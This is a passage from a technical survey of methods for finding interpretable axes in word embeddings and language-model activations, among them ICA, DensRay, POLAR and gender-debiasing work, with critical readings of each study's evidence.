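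On whitened vectors, varimax becomes a form of ICA. The second term of the Crawford-Ferguson criterion is then nearly constant, and the first is smallest when the sum of the fourth powers of all the values, a measure of kurtosis, is largest. The usual ICA program, FastICA, replaces the fourth power with $\log\cosh x$, which grows only about as fast as $|x|$ when $x$ is large. A few words with extreme values therefore affect the direction of an axis less, which probably explains much of the difference between 1.26 and 1.57.

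In Musil and Mareček's five-word intrusion test, people also found the intruder more often with ICA, for 42% of the ends of its components against 31% for word2vec dimensions. With GPT-4 as the judge, the figures were 51% and 27%, so ICA reached the practical ceiling of about 50%. With GPT-3.5, principal components did slightly worse than the word2vec dimensions they came from. In roughly 360 of the 512 ICA components, most of the words for which that component was the strongest lay on one side. Musil and Mareček suspect that the other components are mainly noise.

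### Ferrari as cars plus Italian

On ICA axes, a word can often be described as a combination of a few meanings. Yamagiwa and colleagues give the examples of "ferrari", which has large values on an axis for cars and an axis for Italian things, and "kurosawa", which combines film and Japanese. To test how few values are needed, they kept only the ten largest of each word's 300 values and set the rest to zero. With ICA, the right answer was then among the top ten candidates for 37% of analogies, compared with 18% for varimax and 13% for principal components. With all 300 values, the figure was 54% for every method, as it must be, since the methods only rotate the same vectors.

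Whitening lowered the score because it stretches the space. Without whitening, the score with all 300 values was 62%. Finding the rotation on the whitened vectors and then applying it to the unwhitened ones restored the score to 62%, and ten values per word were enough to reach 41%.

Musil and Mareček combined pairs of components by multiplying each word's values on the two and listing the words with the largest products. Combining the sound and animal components gave "growl", "barking" and "purr", and combining the clothing and army components gave "fatigues", "uniforms" and "regimental". They picked these examples by hand, so the examples show what is possible but not how typical such results are.

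The components are not fully independent, despite their name. In *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings*, Oyama, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024) measured the remaining dependence between two components $S_i$ and $S_j$ by averaging $S_i^2S_j^2$ over the vocabulary. The average is 1 if the components are independent and higher if the same words tend to have extreme values on both. It was 1.93 for an axis about dishes and one about beer, and 2.32 for DNA and acids, where "ribose" and "deoxyribose" contributed the most. For dishes and an axis of statesmen and astronomers, it was 0.99.

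GPT-4o mini's judgments showed the same pattern, but more weakly. Given the top words of one component, it had to choose whether those of its most strongly linked component or those of a weakly linked one were more closely related. It chose the strongly linked component 69% of the time and the weakly linked one 27% of the time. Many biochemistry words are about both DNA and acids, and no choice of 300 axes will make the two subjects unrelated. ICA's assumption that the components are independent is therefore false for language. The axes are still readable, and the remaining links roughly show which subjects go together.

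### The same axes in seven languages

If ICA finds real structure, it should find the same structure in other sets of word vectors. In theory, it should even undo any invertible linear transformation that training leaves undetermined. Suppose training had produced $Cv$ instead of each word vector $v$, for some invertible matrix $C$. Whitening removes the effect of $C$ except for a rotation, and the third step chooses the rotation from the shape of the data. ICA should therefore find the same components in both sets of vectors, apart from their order and signs.

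Yamagiwa and colleagues applied ICA separately to fastText vectors for English, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Hindi, Chinese and Japanese, using 50,000 words per language. They then used a dictionary to pair axes on which translated words had correlated values. The best matches included axes for first names, ships and the sea, country names, plants and meals. Principal components matched much less well under the same procedure, so choosing the best pairs can't fully explain why the ICA axes matched.

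They found similar matches between fastText and BERT, and even between fastText and models that process only images. One axis shared by fastText and the image models had to do with alcoholic drinks. In BERT, a vector for "shore" had a high value on the ships-and-sea axis when the word meant the edge of the sea, and a value near zero in "shore up".

The word "universal" in the paper's title is too strong for some of its results. If all the axes matched, one could translate a word by looking up the nearest vector in the other language. From English into five European languages, this method found the right word 19.5% of the time with ICA, compared with 85.0% for a rotation fitted to known translations and 0.9% for principal components. When each language's vectors were scrambled with a random matrix, the fitted rotation fell to 18.7%, because no rotation can undo a stretch, while ICA only fell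 to 18.6%. This robustness is impressive, and it is what the theory predicts.

Li, Matsuda and Yanaka (2024), in *Exploring Intra and Inter-language Consistency in Embeddings with ICA*, tested whether ICA finds the same components each time it is run. FastICA starts from random values, so its results can differ between runs. They ran it ten times on each language and grouped the components that recurred. On a scale where 1 means a perfectly repeatable component, 118 of the 300 English groups scored above 0.8, as did 104 of the Chinese and 64 of the Japanese.

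They then compared 118 components from each language using statistical tests that accounted for the many possible pairs. They found 47 groups of matching components, 26 of which included all three languages. One group was about fishing, with "boat", "sail" and "buoy" in English and words for fisherman and whaling in the other two languages. Others covered religion, film, mathematics and war.

Five people who knew all three languages judged whether the matched axes were similar enough. Their agreement score (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.364, which Li and colleagues take as fair support for the matches. But kappa measures how much the judges agreed with each other, not how often they said yes. The reported chance level of 0.531 implies that the judges gave one of the two answers about 62% of the time, but we can't tell from it which answer that was.

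A few dozen subjects, such as war and food, seem to produce the same kind of axis across almost all languages, corpora and runs. The rest of the 300 axes vary more.

### Following a word through time

Readable axes can be used to explain how a word's meaning has changed. *SCDTour* (Aida and Bollegala, 2025) uses skip-gram vectors from two collections of American English, one from the 1810s to the 1860s and the other from the 1960s to the 2010s. A low cosine between a word's old and new vectors suggests that its meaning has shifted, and the axes should show what it shifted from and to.

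Two hundred axes are a lot to look through, so SCDTour merges them. An earlier method, Axis Tour, arranges ICA axes in a line so that neighbours have similar top words, then combines neighbouring axes into one. Arranging the axes is a version of the travelling salesman problem, the problem of finding the shortest route through a set of cities. SCDTour also places axes of similar importance together. It measures each axis's importance by removing it and recording how much worse the vectors become at detecting changes of meaning. A number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 sets the weight given to importance in the arrangement.

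"Graft" was once mainly a gardening term and is now also a surgical one. With 20 merged axes and $\lambda=0.25$, the strongest axis for "graft" in the earlier period had the top words "pear, vine, tree, elm, pendulous", and the strongest in the later period had "respiratory, chronic, infection, pulmonary, renal". "Chairman", which has kept its meaning, had its largest value on the same political axis in both periods. With $\lambda=0$, the gardening sense of "graft" was lost. Principal components didn't give sensible words for "graft" even with 100 dimensions.

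The method is less reliable than these two words suggest. For "plane", whose meaning shifted from geometry to aircraft, the method with 20 axes gave "z, q, w, g, arc" for the old sense, which is reasonable for geometry. For the new sense it gave "earnings, liquidate, regulator, depositor, underwrite", which doesn't fit aircraft. With five axes, no method gave readable results for any of the words.

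Aida and Bollegala also report that SCDTour ranked words by amount of change better than PCA or ICA with 20, 50 or 100 dimensions. The comparison is uneven because they used performance on the same change-detection task, which has only 37 target words, both to measure the importance of each axis and to choose the settings of the underlying vectors.

### ICA in current language models

Researchers had mostly dismissed ICA as a tool for large language models, but Liu and Han argue that the problem was the software. A few extremely long vectors and a few components that never converge can keep FastICA from finishing. On a million vectors from each layer of GPT-2 Small, the standard procedure succeeded in 2 of 12 layers. It succeeded in 10 when Liu and Han first scaled every vector to length 1 and accepted a result once 95% of the components had converged. For the remaining layers, they kept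 halving the number of components until the procedure worked.

They applied this to GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B and drew 50 components at random from each model, leaving out any that hadn't settled. Expert annotators wrote a label for the stronger end of each:

| | High confidence | Medium | Low | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 44 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 43 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
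| Qwen 3.5 2B | 40 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 127 | 8 | 7 | 8 |

Besides reading the top examples, the annotators wrote new sentences that should activate the component and close variants that shouldn't. A component labelled "gaming language" had a value of 21.5 in "Don't fight before dragon unless our jungler has Smite up" and 0.2 in a sentence of the same form about leaving before dinner. A second expert checked all 127 high-confidence labels with new pairs of sentences, found 121 supported and 6 partly supported, and made many of the labels more precise. For example, "scientific research, citation" was narrowed to the full stop after the title in a scientific reference.

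These controls are better than those in most studies of this kind. Tests on new sentences guard against labels that fit only the top examples of one dataset, which was the problem with BERT's neurons. But the second expert knew the first label, and the annotators didn't label random directions for comparison. That comparison matters because people had found patterns in most random directions of BERT.

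Many of the components are also easy cases. The largest group, 54 of the 150, responds mainly to a particular word or symbol, such as "very", "if" or a semicolon. This is partly because the method searches for extreme distributions, which makes components that need little context easier to find. Liu and Han measured how many tokens of context a component needs before it responds, and the components least like a bell curve tended to need the fewest (the rank correlations were between −0.41 and −0.50). The component for "after" has an excess kurtosis of 298 and needs only the word itself. One in Gemma that responds when a text refers back to one of two things just mentioned has an excess kurtosis of 9.8 and needs 8.6 tokens on average.

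### What king and queen share

Liu and Han also applied ICA to the models' lookup tables, which hold one static vector per token. In Qwen's table, "king" and "queen" both have a large value on a component they labelled "Royal", so the direction that the famous analogy implies does exist. "Queen" also has large values on "Woman, Female" and on a component for the letter Q. "King" has large values on components for the letter K, word form and common tokens, but no male component is among its five strongest.

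"Actor" and "actress" are uneven in the same way. They share components for acting and film, but only "actress" has a prominent one for gender. "Father" and "mother" are more even, since "father" has a "Men, Male" component and "mother" has a "Woman, Female" one. In this table, then, the step from "king" to "queen" looks more like adding "female" than replacing "male" with "female", a difference that the analogy's arithmetic doesn't show.

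### Compared with sparse autoencoders

ICA takes little computing power compared with training sparse autoencoders. Liu and Han cite Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of sparse autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models. Making the collection took more than 20% of the computing power used to train GPT-3.

The two methods' results partly overlap. For each ICA component, Liu and Han looked for the autoencoder feature with the most similar direction. Most components had a moderately close match, some had a close one, and some had none. The best match for the "after" component had a cosine similarity of 0.44 and was the most active feature on that component's top example. The best match for a component about water had a cosine similarity of 0.10 and was inactive on that component's top example.

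Within a sentence, autoencoder features tended to peak at single tokens, while a financial component from ICA stayed active through "bank", "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash".

Liu and Han then tested how useful the directions are. In one test, a classifier had to recognise the topic of a text from a handful of components or features. ICA did about as well as the public autoencoders and clearly better than principal components. In another, they erased the components or features most closely tied to one topic and checked whether a classifier could no longer recognise that topic but still recognised the others. ICA did better when they erased few, but the autoencoders matched or beat it when they erased many. Liu and Han warn that the second test is sensitive to its settings.

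The comparison also turned up some doubtful labels. A public website describes one Gemma feature as positive affirmations and encouragement, but its closest ICA component was labeled "female-centered narrative", so Liu and Han tested the feature on sentences about women and men. Its value was 99.5 for a sentence about a woman who is passionate about books, travel and beauty, 77.0 for the same sentence about a man, and 40.75 for one about a man who is passionate about cars and football.

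### No more axes than dimensions

Every method in this section multiplies the vectors by a square matrix, so $d$ dimensions yield at most $d$ axes. Most static vectors have 300 dimensions and GPT-2 Small has 768, while autoencoders for the same models have tens of thousands of features. If a space holds more features than dimensions (superposition), no rotation can give each feature its own axis.

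Three features in a plane, 120 degrees apart, show what happens to ICA in that case. Suppose they are independent, equally rare and equally strong. The variance is then the same in every direction, so whitening changes nothing of importance. Along a line at angle $\theta$ to the first feature, the excess kurtosis is proportional to

$$\cos^4\theta+\cos^4(\theta+120^\circ)+\cos^4(\theta+240^\circ)=\frac98$$

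for every $\theta$. Each direction in the plane has exactly half the excess kurtosis of a single feature, including the three directions along which the features lie. A program that maximises kurtosis has nothing to go on and will return whatever pair of axes it started near. This may be one reason why many of the 300 English components failed to recur from run to run, though noise and too little data would have the same effect.

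Real spaces are less symmetrical, and features that are common or strong enough can still have their own axis, as war, food and first names evidently do. A property that matters for only a few hundred words has to share an axis with others, so rotation won't isolate it.

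## Starting from a chosen property

With ICA, people name the axes after the method has produced them. Someone interested in a particular property, such as size, sentiment or gender, can instead build an axis for it or check which of the existing coordinates vary with it.

### A line from small to large

The simplest named axis is the difference between two word vectors. Subtracting the vector for "small" from the vector for "large" gives a direction, and the dot product of that direction with the vector for "horse" roughly estimates how big a horse is. *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features* (Grand, Blank and colleagues, 2022) uses such directions to get past a limit of cosine similarity. Cosine similarity gives only one number for each pair of words, so it can't capture both that dolphins and alligators are close in size and that they differ greatly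 in how dangerous they are.

A single pair of opposites gives a poor line for a property. *Semantic projection* (Grand, Blank and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the paper, therefore used three words for each end. For size, these were "large", "big" and "huge" against "small", "little" and "tiny", and the line was the average of the nine possible differences. Across all the properties, a single difference had an average cosine of only 0.533 with the mean of the other eight, an angle of about 58 degrees, even though it shares a word with four of them. The cosine with the lines for other properties was much lower, at 0.095, so the nine differences do have something in common.

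To test the axes, Grand and colleagues had 25 people rate the members of a category on a sliding scale, for example animals from "small, little, or tiny" to "large, big, or huge". There were nine categories, including clothing, cities, sports and first names, and 17 properties. The researchers chose 56 combinations that made sense, then dropped four, including clothing by size, because the raters hardly agreed with each other. They report that the projections recovered human judgements across a range of categories and properties.

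This is good evidence that the vectors contain the information, but it doesn't show when to use a given axis. The dot product produces a size score for "tennis" just as it does for "horse", and people had to decide that sports should be compared by danger rather than size.

### Learning the axis from labelled words

Many properties have no obvious pair of opposites, or have long lists of labelled words that would make a better guide. Rothe, Ebert and Schütze (2016), in *Ultradense Word Embeddings by Orthogonal Transformation*, start from such a list, with each word marked +1 or −1 (positive or negative, concrete or abstract). Their method, Densifier, looks for a rotation after which the first coordinate separates the two groups. If $q$ is the direction of the new first axis, with length 1, Densifier makes this as large as possible:

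$$\alpha\sum_{\text{different labels}}|q\cdot(v-w)|\;-\;(1-\alpha)\sum_{\text{same label}}|q\cdot(v-w)|$$

The first sum runs over pairs of words with different labels, which should end up far apart on the axis. The second runs over pairs with the same label, which should end up close together. The number $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two sums. Because the transformation is a rotation, everything else the vectors encode stays in the remaining coordinates.

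Densifier searches for the rotation in small steps, and after each step it has to repair the matrix so that it is a rotation again. Dufter and Schütze (2019), in *Analytical Methods for Interpretable Ultradense Word Embeddings*, found that squaring the distances makes the search unnecessary. The quantity then becomes $q^{T}Aq$, with

$$A=\alpha_{\neq}\sum_{\text{different labels}}(v-w)(v-w)^{T}-\alpha_{=}\sum_{\text{same label}}(v-w)(v-w)^{T}$$

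and a standard result of linear algebra says that the best $q$ is the eigenvector of $A$ with the largest eigenvalue. They call this DensRay. The other eigenvectors supply the remaining axes, all at right angles, in order of how well they separate the labels.

Here is a case small enough to do by hand. "Love" and "peace" are positive, "hate" and "war" negative:

| | Original vector | First DensRay axis | Second axis |
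|---|---|---|---|
| love | (1, 0) | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| peace | (0, 1) | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| hate | (0, −1) | −0.71 | 0.71 |
| war | (−1, 0) | −0.71 | −0.71 |

Neither original coordinate separates the positive words from the negative ones, since "peace" and "hate" both have 0 on the first and "love" and "war" both have 0 on the second. If the two weights are chosen to turn the sums into averages over pairs, $A$ has 0.5 in both diagonal cells and 1.5 in the other two. Its largest eigenvalue is 2, with eigenvector (0.71, 0.71), and the axis in that direction separates all the positive words from all the negative ones. The second axis happens to separate feelings from politics, although that distinction was not part of the chosen property.

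In tests on real vectors, one axis was enough to capture sentiment, even though sentiment was spread over a large part of the original coordinates. Rothe and colleagues scored their axes by Kendall's $\tau$, which measures how well two rankings agree and is 1 when they are identical. When they trained a linear formula to combine the original coordinates of 300-dimensional word2vec vectors, the score began to fall once they kept fewer than 200 coordinates. With principal components, it began to fall once they kept fewer than 100 components. With Densifier, the score was almost the same for one dimension as for many.

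Vectors that were small from the start gave a weaker sentiment axis. Word2vec vectors with 400 dimensions, trained on Twitter, reached a $\tau$ of 0.661, while 60-dimensional vectors trained in the same way reached 0.568. Training seems to need the extra dimensions to pick up the information, even if a rotation can later concentrate it in fewer of them.

The method also needs few labels, and about 300 labeled words were enough for near-full performance. On a shared task in which programs predict how positive a word or phrase is, an axis learned from 77 words scored 0.627, compared with 0.626 for the best earlier system. In the Twitter vectors, the words at the positive end included "#blessed" and "#happy", although the training list contained no hashtags.

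The frequency axis did worse than the concreteness axis, with a $\tau$ of 0.361 against 0.623 in English. Rothe and colleagues suggest that rare words can occur in the same contexts as common ones, so context is a poor guide to frequency. This seems to conflict with Mu and Viswanath's finding that the largest directions in word vectors mostly reflect frequency. But the test words all came from the 5,000 most frequent in the vocabulary, while the axis was trained to separate the top 2,000 from words at ranks 20,000 to 22,000. An axis could do that well and still rank common words poorly.

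DensRay and Densifier are about equally accurate. Over eight tests on sentiment and concreteness in five languages, Dufter and Schütze measured an average $\tau$ of 0.581 for DensRay and 0.580 for Densifier. DensRay is more reliable, since Densifier's result sometimes dropped sharply for particular samples of the training words. A linear classifier, the support vector machine, beat both with 0.618, and it also yields an axis, the line at right angles to its boundary between the two classes. DensRay's advantage over the classifier is therefore convenience, because it gives a complete set of ordered axes in one calculation.

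### A whole space of opposites

When each chosen property gets its own axis, most dimensions still have no name. *The POLAR Framework* (Mathew, Sikdar and colleagues, 2020) names every dimension by adapting Osgood's scales, on which people placed words between two opposites. POLAR takes 1,468 pairs of opposites, such as cold and hot, from existing collections and computes each word's position between them.

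For every pair $i$ it forms the difference vector $d_i$, as in semantic projection. But it doesn't take dot products. It looks for the values $e_1,\dots,e_N$ that rebuild the word's vector out of the differences:

$$w=\sum_{i=1}^{N}e_i\,d_i$$

The two calculations can give different results, even ones with opposite signs. Suppose that in two dimensions the step from "cold" to "hot" is (1, 0), the step from "hard" to "soft" is (0.6, 0.8), and "Alaska" is at (−0.68, 0.16).

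| | Cold to hot | Hard to soft |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product with "Alaska" | −0.68 | −0.28 |
| POLAR value | −0.8 | 0.2 |

The POLAR values are right in the sense that −0.8 × (1, 0) + 0.2 × (0.6, 0.8) gives back Alaska's vector, (−0.68, 0.16). Alaska is cold and rather hard by dot product, but cold and slightly soft according to POLAR. They differ because the two scales overlap, and the dot product counts some of Alaska's coldness a second time as hardness, which POLAR avoids. However, a word's POLAR value on one scale depends on which other scales are in the list.

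With 1,468 scales and 300 dimensions, infinitely many sets of scale values reproduce the same word vector. POLAR uses the pseudoinverse of the matrix of differences, which picks the set with the smallest sum of squares. This works poorly when the number of scales is close to 300, because some scales nearly duplicate others and there are too few extra scales to keep the values small. For example, let "cold" to "hot" be (1, 0) and "chilly" to "warm" be (0.995, 0.1). A word at (0, 0.1), which is close to zero, gets −0.995 on the first scale and 1 on the second, so it is rated both very cold and very warm. Mathew and colleagues omitted the region around 300 from their plots because the results there were unreliable.

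These are some of the scores with all the scales (the last two rows are correlations with human ratings, times 100):

| | word2vec | with POLAR | GloVe | with POLAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News about religion (%) | 81.2 | 84.9 | 87.6 | 85.2 |
| Sentiment (%) | 81.6 | 82.1 | 80.8 | 81.8 |
| Analogies (%) | 74.0 | 70.4 | 75.1 | 72.7 |
| WordSim-353 | 70.0 | 64.3 | 64.6 | 73.3 |
| SimLex-999 | 44.2 | 43.3 | 37.4 | 45.5 |

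The classification results change little, as expected, because so many differences almost certainly span all 300 dimensions. POLAR is then a reversible linear change of coordinates, which loses no information. It also stretches the space, and we have seen that stretching alone can raise or lower similarity scores by this much, so the gains for GloVe are not evidence that the new vectors contain more meaning.

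Each scale has a name, but every word has a value on all 1,468 scales, so in practice people look at the largest few. For "phone", the top five were mobile–stationary, fix–science, ear–eye, solo–symphonic and dumb–philosophical. The first and third make sense, and on a generous reading so does "dumb" (as the opposite of a smartphone), but "fix" and "science" are not opposites in any ordinary sense.

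Mathew and colleagues also tested POLAR with human annotators. For each of 100 words, three annotators saw ten scales, five of them POLAR's top choices and five from the lower half of its ranking, and picked the five that described the word best. The scale that most annotators chose was among POLAR's five for 87.6% of the words, where chance would give 50%. Their top two scales were both among POLAR's five for 66.7% of the words (chance 22%), and their top five all were for 8.6% (chance 0.5%). The annotators agreed with each other on only 2.4 of five scales on average, so the last figure could hardly have been high. The test was fairly easy because the wrong answers were scales on which the word had small values. It shows that POLAR's top five are better than the bottom half, but not whether they are better than the next fifty.

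### Naming the dimensions during training

All these methods repair vectors that somebody has already trained. Some of the researchers behind the SEMCAT categories instead changed the training itself. In *Imparting Interpretability to Word Embeddings while Preserving Semantic Structure*, they took 300 groups of words from Roget's Thesaurus, such as WARFARE, FOOD and GOVERNMENT, and assigned one to each of the 300 dimensions. Then they added a term to GloVe's objective. For every pair of words $i$ and $j$, it increases GloVe's squared error by

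$$k\Big(\sum_{l:\,i\in F_l}g(w_{i,l})+\sum_{l:\,j\in F_l}g(\tilde w_{j,l})\Big)$$

where $F_l$ is the group assigned to dimension $l$ and $k=0.1$. The function $g$ is a charge that shrinks as the coordinate grows: $\frac12e^{-2x}$ below 0.5, and $1/(4ex)$ above it. If "battle" belongs to WARFARE and WARFARE has dimension 36, a small or negative 36th coordinate for "battle" is expensive. Once the coordinate is large, the charge nearly vanishes and GloVe can do as it likes.

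Unlike the original objective, the new term uses coordinates one at a time, so a rotation that moved "battle" away from axis 36 would now increase the loss. The groups contain only 16,242 of the 287,847 words in the vocabulary, and the term fixes the axes by acting on about 33,000 of some 90 million numbers. GloVe's own term then affects the other words too. For example, "mujahideen" and "insurgency" ended up near the top of the WARFARE dimension although neither is in the thesaurus group.

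Five people took a word intrusion test, which mixes one outsider with four of a dimension's top words. On average, they found the outsider for 71% of the dimensions, compared with 28% for ordinary GloVe. Accuracy on analogies barely changed (71.15% against 70.99%), and the average correlation with human similarity ratings rose from 0.552 to 0.579. On movie reviews, the paper reports a rise from 72.6% to 78.3%, but another of its tables lists 77.3% for ordinary 300-dimensional GloVe on the same task, which would make the gain about one point.

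The team also tested a simpler method that skips this training. They averaged the GloVe vectors of each thesaurus group and used each word's dot products with the 300 averages as its new vector. By their automatic score, the resulting dimensions were about as readable as the trained ones. But accuracy on analogies about meaning fell from 78.9% to 12.4%, while the trained vectors scored 80.0%. The averages overlap heavily, so words that differ in many ways get similar vectors.

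Some dimensions did not fit their names. A dimension defined by a word list also picks up other senses of the words on the list. The top word of the TASTE dimension, for example, was "polish", with "kraków", "warsaw" and "katarzyna" further down. "Polish" was on the list in the sense of refinement, but the training text apparently had no capital letters, so the word's vector also represented the nationality and brought in other Polish words.

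### Does a named axis hold the whole property?

An accurately named axis may capture only part of what the vectors encode about a property. Gender is the clearest test because researchers have tried to remove it from the vectors.

In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) studied 300-dimensional word2vec vectors trained on Google News. They computed the differences between the vectors in ten word pairs, including "she" − "he", "woman" − "man" and "Mary" − "John". The differences aren't parallel, partly because some words have other uses (one can "man" a station). But one principal component explained most of their variance, and Bolukbasi and colleagues took this component as the gender direction, $g$. Among occupations, "homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" lay furthest towards the female end, and "maestro", "skipper" and "protege"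 furthest towards the male end. Ten crowd workers judged how stereotyped each occupation was, and their judgments had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the occupations' positions on the "she" − "he" line.

To remove the bias, they subtracted the gender component from every word that isn't gendered by definition and rescaled the result to length 1:

$$w'=\frac{w-(w\cdot g)\,g}{\|w-(w\cdot g)\,g\|}$$

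They also adjusted pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that a neutral word like "babysit" is equally far from both.

This worked by their own measures. Crowd workers judged 19% of the top 150 "she"–"he" analogies to be stereotyped beforehand and 6% afterwards. The answer to "he is to doctor as she is to" changed from "nurse" to "physician". Scores on two similarity tests and one analogy test changed by no more than half a point.

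Those unchanged scores suggest that removing the gender component barely changes which words are close together, so stereotypes can survive it. Suppose "receptionist" and "hairdresser" both have a gender component of 0.2 and a cosine of 0.5. Gender contributes 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04, to that cosine. After the removal, the cosine is (0.5 − 0.04)/0.96, or about 0.48. The two words are still neighbours, and a word surrounded by stereotypically female words is easy to recognise as one of them, whatever its own value on $g$.

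Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that this happens on a large scale. They examined Bolukbasi and colleagues' vectors and GN-GloVe, by Jieyu Zhao and colleagues. GN-GloVe resembles the thesaurus method in that it trains GloVe to collect gender in the last coordinate, which users can then drop. For each set, they took the words that were most biased in ordinary vectors, excluding those gendered by definition. A clustering program split 1,000 of these words into two groups without seeing labels. A classifier trained on 1,000 labelled words predicted the gender association of 4,000 others. Chance accuracy is 50% on both tests.

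| | Ordinary vectors | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters, Bolukbasi and colleagues' method | 99.9% | 92.5% |
| Clusters, GN-GloVe | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier, Bolukbasi and colleagues' method | 98.25% | 88.88% |
| Classifier, GN-GloVe | 98.65% | 96.53% |

The k-means algorithm they used separates two clusters by a flat boundary halfway between their centres. So even after $g$ is removed, the space contains another single direction that sorts 92.5% of these words by their old association. No one had named that direction, and removing it too might well expose a third such direction.

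The information that survives may not be about gender. The words with the strongest bias included "bra", "petite" and "breastfeeding" on one side and "rookie", "training camp" and "journeyman" on the other, and a program could separate many of these by subject (clothing and family versus sport). Bolukbasi and colleagues had noticed this difficulty, which they called indirect bias, and pointed out that "mathematician" and "geometry" are both male-leaning but are similar for good reasons. Repeating the test after removing a random direction would be a useful comparison, since the extreme words on any axis tend to share subjects.

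The distinction matters little to Gonen and Goldberg, because a program that screens résumés could discriminate just as well through sport and clothing. But it matters for interpreting the vectors, because it explains what went wrong. In the training text, gender correlates with jobs, hobbies and clothes, each of which has its own directions. The axis $g$ is a fair measure of a word's association with gender, but that association is also recorded in all the properties that correlate with gender, so no single coordinate can capture all of it.

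Dufter and Schütze saw a milder version of this with DensRay. They removed its gender dimension and compared each occupation's cosine similarity with "man" and with "woman". Before the removal, the largest gap towards "woman" was 0.23, for "actress". Afterwards, the largest was about half that, for "lawyer".

### Searching the existing coordinates

The other approach is to keep the original axes and find which ones respond to a chosen property. This makes little sense for word2vec, because another training run would rotate the axes. It makes more sense for a transformer such as BERT, whose published coordinates are fixed and include some that stand out from the rest.

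Fahim Dalvi and colleagues (2019) did this by ranking neurons, as they call the coordinates. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts, say, whether a verb is in the past tense from a weighted sum of the coordinates, and ranked the coordinates by their weights. These weights can be misleading. A coordinate with very large values (an outlier dimension) can have a large effect even with a tiny weight. And if two coordinates carry the same information, the probe may split the weight between them, so each looks half as important as it would alone.

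Lucas Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2020) proposed intrinsic probing, which looks for the best small set of coordinates. Testing every set is impractical, as 768 coordinates already form 294,528 pairs. Their probe makes each test fast by fitting one multidimensional bell curve, a Gaussian, to the vectors of each class. A Gaussian consists of an average for each coordinate and a table of how the coordinates vary together. To get the curve for coordinates 17 and 203 alone, one deletes the entries for all the others, without retraining. The search can then add coordinates one at a time, always choosing the one that helps most.

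Karwa and Singh (2025), in *Disentangling Linguistic Features with Dimension-Wise Analysis of Vector Embeddings*, read this line of work as suggesting that linguistic properties often sit in a few focal dimensions. Their own study uses pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, such as "The project is successful" and "The project is not successful". Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote 1,000 pairs for each property. Karwa and Singh averaged the token vectors from a model's last layer to get one vector per sentence, and gave each dimension $d$ an importance score for each property:

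$$\mathrm{EDI}_d=0.6\,(-\log p_d)+0.2\,M_d+0.2\,R_d$$

Here $p_d$ comes from a Wilcoxon test of whether the dimension shifts consistently from the first sentence to the second. $M_d$ is the mutual information between the dimension's value and the sentence's place in the pair. $R_d$ is the dimension's weight in a classifier that keeps only the 20 most useful dimensions, or zero if the dimension is not one of them. Each part is scaled to between 0 and 1 before the three are added.

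In BERT, 13 dimensions scored 0.8 or more for negation, and dimension 544 scored highest at 0.9987. For synonyms, as in "The music was calming" and "The music was soothing", the top score was 0.8751 and the second was 0.7744. For pairs of unrelated sentences, used as a control, the top score was 0.3683.

The scores are hard to compare between properties. With unrelated sentences, every dimension had the same Wilcoxon result, so the first part of the formula contributed nothing and no score could exceed 0.4. A top score of 0.3683 is close to that ceiling, even though there was nothing to find. It seems that a high score mainly means that a dimension ranks near the top on all three measures for its property. How much the dimension reveals is a question for the classifiers, which had to tell first sentences from second ones:

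| Property (BERT) | Accuracy, all 768 dimensions | Top dimensions needed for 95% of that | Accuracy, 100 lowest-ranked | Best accuracy, 25 chosen for another property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 99.3% | 11 | 58.0% | 91.0% (tense) |
| Polarity ("passed", "failed") | 97.8% | 8 | 55.8% | 89.5% (negation) |
| Factuality ("is", "could be") | 99.8% | 4 | 59.8% | 96.5% (tense) |
| Quantity ("two", "several") | 100% | 9 | 64.3% | 90.3% (intensifiers) |
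| Tense | 99.8% | 11 | 46.3% | 91.5% (unrelated sentences) |
| Active or passive | 100% | 30 | 52.0% | 84.0% (definiteness) |
| Synonyms | 74.0% | 392 | 46.3% | 61.8% (quantity) |
| Unrelated sentences | 52.0% | 1 | 45.8% | 53.3% (active or passive) |

A handful of the top-ranked dimensions can predict a property fairly well, while the lowest-ranked hundred predict it poorly, often no better than guessing. Karwa and Singh conclude that each property is concentrated in a small set of dimensions.

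The last column makes that conclusion doubtful. Among the sets of dimensions not chosen for tense, the set chosen for the unrelated sentences predicted it best, with 91.5% accuracy. Nothing distinguishes the first sentence from the second in those pairs, so these 25 dimensions are close to an arbitrary selection. The 11 best dimensions for tense reached about 95%. Tense is therefore readable from a few well-chosen dimensions and nearly as readable from many others, as expected of a distributed code. Karwa and Singh interpret the 89.5% accuracy of negation's dimensions on polarity as a sign that the two are related in meaning. They may be right, but that accuracy is weaker evidence if arbitrary dimensions can do about as well.

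The weak result for synonyms is an artefact of the design and is not evidence of how BERT represents them. "Calming" could just as well have come second in its pair, so the classifier had no consistent difference to learn, as Karwa and Singh acknowledge. The classifier still reached 74%, which is surprising. Perhaps Gemini tended to put the more common word first.

Negation has a different weakness, which is that dimension 544 may respond to the word "not" more than to the denial of a statement. Every second sentence contains "not", and averaging the token vectors mixes the vector for "not" into the sentence's. If the other $n$ tokens have the average $m$, adding a token with vector $v$ moves the average by $(v-m)/(n+1)$, which is a large change in a short sentence. (The other vectors also change, since BERT computes each one from the whole sentence.) Testing sentences with "never", "hardly"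 or "failed to" would help to show whether the dimension responds to the word or the denial.

The counts also vary widely between models. Karwa and Singh repeated the analysis with GPT-2 and with MPNet, another transformer. These are the numbers of top dimensions needed:

| | BERT | GPT-2 | MPNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 11 | 6 | 26 |
| Polarity | 8 | 28 | 6 |
| Tense | 11 | 76 | 17 |
| Intensifiers ("surprisingly easy") | 19 | 4 | 347 |
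| Active or passive | 30 | 1 | 263 |

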